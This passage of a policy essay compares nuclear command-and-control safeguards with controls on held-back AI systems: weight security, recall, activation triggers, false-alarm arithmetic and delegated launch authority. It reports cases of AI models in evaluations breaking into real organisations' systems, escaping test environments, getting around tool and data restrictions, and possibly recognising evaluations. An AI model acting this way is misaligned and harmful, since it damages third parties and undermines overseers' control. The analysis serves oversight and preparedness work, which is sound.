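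This works well for a system in storage but much less well for one in use, because computers have to decrypt the weights before they can run the model. A nuclear weapon can stay locked until the day someone uses it, but a model that a company's staff use every day is unlocked every day. Those computers' administrators, or an intruder with the same privileges, may be able to copy the weights while they are decrypted.

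The holder can still make the file hard to move. It might require a second engineer to approve any large transfer out of the data centre, or cap the speed of the outgoing connection. If the weights filled one terabyte and the cap were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, and somebody might notice in that time. Controlling access to computers also helps, because a thief needs enough specialised chips to run a large model. But a thief can rent computers, so this slows a wealthy thief less than a poor one.

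The hardest of Wiesner's four aims is even harder to achieve for model weights. A thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing as it would be after the theft of a warhead. A weapon can disable itself after too many wrong codes, but someone with an encrypted file can make another copy and keep guessing, so the protection depends entirely on the strength of the key. Self-destruction fails too, because the thief can make other copies. Once a thief has a decrypted copy, encryption no longer protects the weights.

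People can also use a model without stealing it. On the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online group gained access to it. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of the company's past practices. The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story about two weeks later, and had reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems, and The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

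None of these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. It didn't need to, because the model was already running for other people. Perfect encryption and a key split among three officials would have made no difference. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, guessed that thousands of people at the approved companies could use the model, and said a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must have access, which is speculation, but his first point is more persuasive. If a scheme counts approved organisations, the number of people who can use the system may be a hundred times that count.

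### What recall requires

A major advantage of hosted access is that the holder can end it. When customers use a model on its developer's computers, the developer can block any request. iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* describes such a withdrawal in June 2026, after a US export control order. The withdrawal did not have to cover every customer. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access.

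To recall a system completely, a holder needs to know everywhere it is running and control the machines there. The holder must also be able to cancel every account and password that gives access to the system, including those it gave to contractors. This can fail, as the April group shows, because a company cannot cancel access it doesn't know about. If the system is an agent, the holder also has to stop work already in progress and find any programs the agent has started on other computers. An expiry date in a legal order has no effect on the system unless somebody can do all this when the date arrives.

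None of these controls work on a copied model file. A person who runs the weights on their own computers sends the developer no requests to refuse. The developer might wrap the model in software that needs fresh permission every day, but anyone with the decrypted weights can run them with different software.

A government may want to use a company's held-back system in an emergency. If the company runs the system on its own servers, it has a veto in practice, whatever the contract says, because its engineers can turn the system off. If the company hands over the weights, the government can do as it likes, and the company's conditions hold only if the government chooses to honour them. The PAL gave the United States a middle option, because it could station a bomb in Germany while Americans kept the code. Specialised chips that decrypt a model internally and prevent its export might one day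 do something similar for weights, but they would have to withstand tampering by an owner with physical possession and plenty of time.

### Models that did not wait

Authorisation codes stop people from using a weapon without permission, but they don't prevent accidental detonation, which nuclear engineers also had to guard against. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One went through most of its normal arming sequence as it fell. Sandia's investigators concluded that a single switch, still in the "safe" position, had prevented an explosion.

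AI systems have also acted without an order. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". A second company, Modal Labs, then said that OpenAI's agent had entered its systems too (Fortune, 2026). The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

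Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests, and both developers confirmed this.

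Nobody ordered any of these intrusions. In Anthropic's case, human error is part of the explanation, because the testers had asked for an attack and had misinformed the model about the target. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what happened to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

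A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute supports the same conclusion. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions against real targets. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Correcting the false briefing would therefore not have been enough, at least for that model in that scenario.

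None of these cases shows a stored system activating itself, because people had already started every model. Testers had deliberately removed the usual cyber safeguards from Anthropic's models and from the one in the British test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Better isolation of the test computers would probably have prevented most of the harm.

Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That is rare for a single test, but a developer that repeated all those tests under the same conditions should expect about six more. Rules about who may give the order would not change that number, because no official would receive a request they could refuse.

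The approvals would have to come earlier, when someone connects a capable system to a network, removes its safeguards or gives it new tools. These steps look like routine technical work, and one engineer can often do them alone. The two-person rule suits them better than it suits the final order. Before a test begins, a second engineer could use equipment that the system under test cannot alter to check that the computers have no route to the internet.

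The barrier has to hold even if the system tries to get past it, so telling the system to stay within limits is not enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder cases, some from ordinary work inside the company, in which Claude got around restrictions on data or on its own web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins. But a system that gets around small restrictions may also get around an instruction to wait for authorisation.

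A holder could avoid much of this by keeping the weights encrypted, offline and idle, but activation would then be more likely to fail. An emergency defender that nobody has run in realistic conditions may not work when it is needed, and realistic conditions produced the incidents of 2026. Nuclear engineers did not face this problem, because they could test a bomb's electronics without any danger that the bomb would select a target on its own.

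The holder may not know that its system has acted. Anthropic identified the January intrusion only in August. PBS reported that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure told the company they had not noticed anything. Some of the milder cases involved websites of US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House about them. If the websites had belonged to a rival government that noticed the activity, its officials would have had to work out from the traces alone whether it was a test gone wrong or the start of an attack.

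## What should count as a trigger, and how often alarms are false

An official who finds traces of an AI agent inside a government network has to decide whether they justify activating the government's own held-back system. This decision is easier if the government has already defined what counts as a trigger. There are four kinds of trigger: an observed attack, a rival's capability passing a measured level, a set date or the end of a waiting period, and a leader's judgment.

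### What each trigger asks people to observe

An observed attack is the trigger closest to nuclear practice. Defenders would look for break-ins, stolen passwords, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, or equipment that stops working. The owner of the network would usually see these first, followed by a security contractor or a government cyber agency. Because something has happened, other people can examine the evidence afterwards. But a third party that wanted two rivals to fight could attack one of them from computers rented in the other's country. A rival might also stage small break-ins to find out what leads the defender to activate its reserve system.

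A capability trigger would let a government activate its system once a rival's AI can do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer can properly test an unreleased one, so everyone else has to guess from leaks, chip purchases or intelligence reports. A rival can exaggerate its results to look strong or hide them to look harmless. The model itself may also distort the results. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a model that could tell when its developers were evaluating it, which cast doubt on whether later tests would mean anything. A capability trigger would also let a government act against a rival that has not attacked anyone.

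Checking a date or waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models, takes only a calendar. Nobody can fake the date, but somebody has to decide when the waiting period starts, and a developer could avoid restarting it by calling a retrained model an update of the old one. A waiting period works better for allowing activation than for requiring it, because 14 days gives staff time to look for problems but is no evidence that anyone needs the system.

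A leader's judgment can take into account whatever the other three triggers leave out, such as a threat made in private or a diplomat's report. But it involves no measurement, so nobody can show later that the condition was not met. An adversary or an ambitious adviser who wants to set off this trigger only has to control what the leader reads.

### How sure the holder has to be

None of these triggers gives certainty, so the holder needs to know how much doubt to accept. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, Lf the loss from wrongful activation and Lm the loss from failed activation. Turning the system on is a mistake only if the threat is not real, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × Lf. Leaving it off is a mistake only if the threat is real, so the expected loss is p × Lm. Activation is the better choice when its expected loss is the smaller of the two, which is the case when

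p > Lf / (Lf + Lm)

If failing to activate the system when an alarm is real would do nine times as much harm as activating it on a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The holder should then activate it whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above one in ten, even if the alarm is probably false.

Most of the disagreement will be about the formula's inputs. Lm should include only losses that activation would prevent. If a defensive AI has an even chance of failing, Lm falls to 4.5 times Lf and the threshold rises to about 0.18. The correction could be larger for something like Vermeer's hunter/killer AI, which nobody has built. The rule also assumes that the only options are activating now and never activating. Waiting may be better than either when another five minutes would bring better evidence.

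Smaller steps need less evidence. Waking the engineers and loading the software do very little harm if the alarm is false, so even a small probability of attack justifies them. Entering another country's computers needs much stronger evidence.

### What one alarm is worth

People tend to overrate a single alarm because they think about how good the detector is and forget how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on any given day is 1 in 1,000, and the detector raises an alarm on 99% of days with an attack and 1% of days without one.

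Over 100,000 days, there would be 100 days with an attack, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also give false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 days without an attack. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. With a threshold of 0.1, the holder should leave the system off, since 9% is just below the threshold.

A second detector whose errors are independent of the first's would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. When both detectors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91%. If the second does not raise an alarm, the chance returns to the original 0.1%.

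| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| No alarm yet | 0.1% |
| One alarm | 9% |
| One alarm, second independent detector silent | 0.1% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% |
| Two alarms, when the detectors share half their false alarms | 16% |
| One alarm, in a crisis that raises the starting chance to 1 in 100 | 50% |

The weak point is the assumption that the detectors are independent. Suppose half of the first detector's false alarms come from a fault that also affects the second, such as a corrupted data feed. The chance of an attack after two alarms is then only 16%. That is above the threshold, so a holder who believed in the rule would activate, and would be wrong about five times out of six. A holder who wrongly assumed independence would also activate, and be wrong just as often, but would think the chance of an attack was 91%.

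The result is also sensitive to the losses. If officials decide that a failed activation would be eleven times as bad as a wrongful one, instead of nine, the threshold drops to about 0.083 and one alarm is enough. An adviser who wants the system on could therefore persuade the others that failure would be slightly worse than they had thought, without having to fake an alarm.

### Four nuclear false alarms

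The United States has figures on how often a warning system raises false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report on the 1980 alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences that officers called between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America. That is nearly two a week, and there were no attacks. Officers held another 3,703 routine conferences about other events and changes to the sensors. Four cases in those 18 months went up to the next level, a threat assessment conference with more senior people. Nobody has ever convened the highest level, which would bring in the president.

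In one of the four cases, on 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told President Jimmy Carter that officials had judged the warning spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

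Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. The following June, an unrelated fault caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines.

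According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, the same false alarm had lasted six seconds on 28 May and caused no reaction. On 3 June it lasted about 32 minutes. Engineers then installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the fault on 6 June, when the resulting alarm kept bomber crews on alert for 17 minutes. Each time, officers saw that the sensors had detected nothing.

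Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was less than a minute from phoning President Carter about an all-out attack when his assistant called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this night-time call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

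On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked other satellites in the same network and found that they agreed. Chatham House, the British research institute, estimates that eight to 15 minutes were available for checks. Petrov had no confirmation from radar, doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, and knew the satellite system to be unreliable. He reported that the alarm was false, although he later said he had put the odds at 50/50. Sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors had caused the alarm.

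A 50% chance is five times the threshold of 0.1. It is still a poor reason to launch nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, and a country whose weapons can survive an attack loses less by waiting. But Petrov was only deciding what to report. His superiors might have found the odds more useful than his verdict, and being right does not show that his method was sound.

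The last case, on 25 January 1995, began with a real rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but nobody had told the crews. The alarm ended once they saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) differ on how long the alarm lasted, from a few minutes to half an hour.

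President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. A dramatic story would have helped Russia, which looked weak because of the war in Chechnya, and the missile-warning officers, who were trying to prevent another service from taking over their organisation. People who run a warning system may have their own reasons for wanting it to be important.

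### Why the checks worked

In 1979 and 1980 the officers could compare the display with the sensors behind it, which did not share the fault. Petrov's other satellites were a much weaker check because sunlight could cause the same error in them, so he needed a radar to verify the warning independently.

Two alarms can come from a single source. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon both received warnings of an attack, but the messages had passed through the same faulty equipment. The fault inserted the digit 2 at random into the missile counts, so the command posts saw different numbers and became suspicious. If it had sent everyone the same number, the warnings would have seemed to confirm each other.

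It was also lucky that the chip did not fail during a real missile launch. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and one took a path unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would also have shown launches. In criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed to this kind of coincidence and to the danger of a false alarm during a political crisis. Brown worried instead that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

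Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. The same separation makes sense for AI, because engineers who have spent two years building a defensive system will probably be quick to conclude that the attack it was meant for has begun.

An alarm can have consequences even while people are dismissing it. On 3 June a Pentagon duty officer convened a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway, because its procedures called for preparations whenever such a conference met.

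### Recognising an AI attack

Evidence of a cyberattack is less reliable than the heat of a missile's engine, because it consists of computer records that the attacker may have changed. Even accurate records often don't identify the attacker, who can go through hijacked machines in several countries, so the last address in the log may belong to another victim. Participants in RAND's exercises struggled with this problem.

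It is harder still to tell whether a person is in charge. Analysts could look for activity that is too fast for a human, or for hundreds of simultaneous break-ins, each adjusted in response to the others. But human hackers also use automated tools, and someone might direct an AI agent for an hour and then leave it to continue alone. A group could also make its own attack look like the work of a runaway model so that nobody looks for the people behind it. The answer affects the response, because a government can threaten or telephone another government, but it has to remove an escaped model from every machine it has reached.

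The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the Norwegian rocket more than the faulty chip. The intrusions were real, so a second set of logs would only have confirmed them, and logs could not show that no government had intended an attack. The fastest way to find out would be to ask the developer, and Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people who know about AI and national security. Asking helps only if the developer knows what its models have done, and Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August.

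In RAND's main study of the problem, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. They also found no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and a set of criteria for detection. Without them, two agencies could disagree about whether the same events meet the trigger.

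Several groups have tried to fill the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The break-ins of 2026 fit neither level well because they happened during tests but affected real companies.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, grades events by their consequences. Its mildest category, "deviation", covers events whose harm stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level emergencies. Damage is easier to agree on than a model's intentions, but the best time to respond may have passed before anyone can add up the damage. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* instead proposes that governments immediately escalate a few kinds of incident, including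 stolen model weights and a developer's loss of control, before anyone has confirmed harm. Acting that early is sensible for sharing information and sending help, but a counterattack requires more evidence.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) comes closest to defining a trigger for a held-back system. It separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. It calls for automatic circuit breakers in accidental incidents and increasingly severe steps in adversarial ones. The lowest of the three levels for adversarial incidents includes closer monitoring and "countermeasure AI deployment", and the next level includes shutting down networks.

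That ranking makes sense if severity means damage to society, since a countermeasure AI leaves the internet running. But if the countermeasure could itself escape control, a network shutdown might be the safer first step. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of the framework, while noting that extreme events may be easier to recognise than minor ones. Yet someone has to know whether an incident is adversarial before choosing between the two kinds of response, and investigators are likely to learn this last.

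Legal deadlines for reporting incidents suit a regulator that wants to investigate, but they are too long for an official who has an hour to decide whether to activate a held-back system. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

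The false alarm rate is the most basic number still missing. Even NORAD kept no records of alarms caused by equipment faults before June 1980, though its staff guessed that there were two or three a year. Any claim that an alarm is "90% reliable" is a guess until somebody measures the rate. A holder could do this by running its AI attack detectors for a year, with no power to activate anything, and counting how often they are wrong.

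### Thresholds that companies and China use

AI companies already have capability thresholds, but they use them to hold models back. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commits to test for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

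A company that cannot rule out that its own model is dangerous has good reason to add safeguards, since unnecessary ones do relatively little harm. But a government should not activate a system against an opponent on that basis, because nobody can ever rule out that a rival's secret model is dangerous. To use a capability threshold as a trigger, the government would need much stronger evidence than the company does, about a model it cannot test.

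Companies can also change their thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that the problem required collective action. The policy director of METR, which tests AI models, warned that moving away from clear yes-or-no thresholds could let the danger rise so gradually that nobody reacts.

China's approach to AI emergencies starts from its general disaster system. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, the standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and set four levels of severity.

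Zhang and colleagues propose using capability thresholds in the first two phases, so that a developer prepares safeguards and then tests for the abilities that require them. For the response phase, they suggest repairing security faults, restricting access to dangerous models and informing the authorities. They do not propose deploying a second AI against the first. China has an advantage because its officials already know the phases from other disasters. The framework still needs a rule for moving from one phase to the next when the evidence is ambiguous, and experience with missile warning suggests that the evidence usually will be ambiguous.

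Chinese regulators have shown they will act on a warning. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns. They did not need much proof, because they could lift such a restriction within days if the concerns proved unfounded.

### Publishing the threshold or keeping it secret

If a threshold is published, rivals know what to avoid, which may deter them. Staff can refuse an activation order if the threshold has not been met, and outsiders notice when the threshold changes. METR's policy director could criticise Anthropic's revision because the earlier promise was public. But a rival who knows that 1,000 infected machines will trigger a response may stop at 900, and anyone who wants to provoke activation knows what to fake.

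A secret threshold makes both tricks harder, but the holder can lower it without anyone noticing, and a rival could cross it without knowing it existed. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how badly secrecy can work between opponents. Brown wanted to make repairs "with a minimum of publicity", but the November alarm had already reached the newspapers. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that "there should be no errors in such matters". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not learned of the warning at the time.

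A compromise is to publish the procedure but have an oversight body keep the exact figures and the details of the sensors secret. The holder would announce which kinds of evidence count, how many independent sources must agree and who assesses them. The holder could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret document, a short code that anyone with the full text can recompute but that does not reveal the text. If an inspector later computes the same code from the document, nobody has changed it since the code was published.

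This would work for attack triggers, where an opponent would exploit the exact numbers. Capability thresholds are better made public, because a developer needs to know a limit to stay below it.

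## Standing orders and automatic activation under time pressure

A government can have a sound threshold and two independent alarms and still respond too late. Whether it responds in time depends on a sum:

response time = detect + assess + convene + decide + transmit + start the system + take effect

The total has to be smaller than the time before serious damage. Suppose a hostile AI agent has entered a government's networks and will do serious damage after 60 minutes. With invented figures, the sum might look like this:

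| Step | Unprepared holder (minutes) | Prepared holder (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | 5 | 5 |
| Assess what it is | 30 | 30 |
| Convene the approvers | 20 | 2 |
| Decide | 15 | 15 |
| Transmit the order | 1 | 1 |
| Start the system | 10 | 1 |
| Take effect | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 96 | 69 |

The prepared holder keeps its approvers on an open line and has already loaded the system onto spare computers. This saves 27 minutes without reducing the time for thinking, but the response is still nine minutes late. Planners could drop the decision step, which would cut the total to 54 minutes. They could also extend the deadline. If engineers can delay the damage by half an hour by disconnecting the most important machines, every step fits with 21 minutes to spare.

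A fully automatic response, with no assessment, meeting or decision by people, would take 22 minutes, compared with 69 minutes with those steps included. Removing the human steps therefore makes a difference only if the damage would come between 22 and 69 minutes after the attack begins. Before giving them up, a holder should find out how many plausible attacks would cause damage within that window.

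Automating the mechanical steps can give leaders more time to think, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues about nuclear forces. Russia and the United States can reportedly re-aim their missiles in ten seconds, so neither has to set aside minutes for it. But automation also leaves fewer obstacles to a mistaken or unauthorised order. Planners have often shortened the human steps too, by making leaders decide faster, giving subordinates permission in advance or letting machines respond.

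### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before any enemy warhead explodes. The purpose is to fire missiles in underground silos before the enemy, who knows their positions, can destroy them.

The president would have only part of a Russian missile's 30-minute flight to decide how to respond. Suppose detection takes one minute, radar confirmation another nine, the emergency conference five, the launch message one and the crews two, and that planners want a margin of three minutes. That adds up to 21 minutes and leaves the president nine. If a submarine's missile arrives in 15 minutes and radar confirms it two minutes after detection, everything except the decision takes 14 minutes and the president has one.

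Knight-Boyle notes that a president under this pressure might order a launch before data from the ground radars arrive. The shortage of time then limits the assessment of the warning as well as the decision. Officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors behind the display, a step a hurried leader would skip.

AI might speed up the assessment by resolving conflicting signals. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* warns that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test scenario for a real attack, because a realistic exercise supplies the same data as a real attack. This claim seems too strong for 1979, when the satellites and radars showed no missiles. It does hold for any exercise that feeds in false data at the sensor level, because only someone who can check other sources would notice the mistake.

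A country could also remove the deadline by keeping no missiles in silos. It would then have no need to launch on warning, and its submarines could answer an attack hours later. Similarly, if an attacker could destroy the only data centre able to run a defensive AI system, officials would feel pressed to activate the system while they still could. Offline copies of the weights and spare computers at several sites would let them wait, although each extra copy would need guarding.

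### Permission in advance

In February 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to imagine a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. He asked whether the commander would not use every weapon at hand. At the time the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get a nuclear order from the president to the forces.

That April, Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further, letting certain commanders order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they had no time or no way to reach the president. Eisenhower worried about giving commanders too much freedom and helped draft the limits.

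The limits had a weakness, because an enemy who cut the telephone lines, or a technical fault, could make it impossible to reach the president. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place.

From 1957 to 1968 another set of standing orders, code-named "Furtherance", covered the president's death or disappearance during an attack on the United States. They called for a "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China, even if China had taken no part in the attack. In October 1968 all the advisers at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders. Johnson agreed, and among other things told commanders to answer a conventional attack only with conventional forces.

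Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last known advance authority to 1992, when the commander of NORAD lost the power to use low-yield weapons in defence of North America. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, attributed the move away from such authority to a gradual recognition that the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also helped, because they let the president respond in time. This suggests that a holder should review any standing permission whenever another step in the time budget gets faster, since permissions tend to outlast the problem that justified them.

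Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for any American cyber operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Other operations also went through a review by several departments. An emergency clause let the defence secretary act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask the president first. The action had to be non-lethal, unlikely to have significant consequences and no larger or longer than the threat required.

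In August 2018, Donald Trump replaced this process with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The government kept the text secret, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate well-defined powers to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. Supporters said the old process had let one department's objections delay an operation for too long. CyberScoop reported in 2022 that a review under Joe Biden would let the Pentagon keep most of its new powers. Because the details are secret, outsiders cannot tell exactly which operations a commander may start without asking the White House.

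The emergency clause of 2012 delegated authority for a single response to a single attack, while the memorandum of 2018 can delegate it for a whole class of operations. The broader permission saves more time, but nobody above the commander has to consider the circumstances of each case.

Giving the commander an AI agent adds a second delegation. The president lets the commander choose the operation, and the commander lets the agent choose the steps. If the president's permission is broad, the agent may make choices that neither the president nor the commander considered. The 2012 clause is therefore the better model for a held-back system.

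### Machines that respond

The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, to make sure that it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues piece together how it worked from interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. Someone switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
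3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrived within a set time, somewhere between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

Accounts of Perimeter conflict. Some former officials said that the Soviet Union studied and possibly developed such a system but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version without the officers in the bunker. Several others confirmed that Perimeter was active but were vague about how much of it was automatic. It seems likely that some such system existed, but much less certain what role people had in it.

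Moscow did not tell Washington about Perimeter, which is odd for a deterrent. According to the former officers, it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted it could wait out an ambiguous warning, because retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him. The automatic system therefore gave leaders more time to decide. The danger moved to the later steps, where an explosion from another cause and a broken communications link might together be mistaken for a successful first strike.

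Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, has to deal with missiles that may arrive a minute or less after coming into view. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes four settings. Three automate increasing amounts of the work but still need a person to act before the ship fires. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at anything that meets conditions the crew has set in advance, unless someone stops it. The captain approves those conditions, and the crew has to switch the mode on.

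Switching on Auto-Special is therefore the real order to fire, given before anyone knows the target. The same applies to the first step of Perimeter. A standing automatic defence built on AI would also work this way. Its holder needs approvers, evidence and a time limit when somebody arms the system, because it will be too late for a careful decision once the system reacts to an attack.

Crews are not always safer than machines. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing.

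During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army units operating the Patriot air and missile defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final say over firing in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

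Scharre's book gives a more troubling account of the second shootdown. The Patriot was in automatic firing mode, with its launchers on standby as a safeguard. When the radar showed what looked like a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired. A holder that loads its AI system early to save time could likewise cause it to act when it meant only to prepare it, unless starting the system and letting it act require separate commands.

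A person with the power to object also needs the means to judge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain from satellites to a confident recommendation to a national leader. The human in the loop knows only what the AI has reported. Horowitz and colleagues point out that operators who leave the work to a machine also lose the skills they need when they suddenly have to take over.

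### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator.

Under the 2023 version of DoDD 3000.09, a weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. People must be able to step in if it starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

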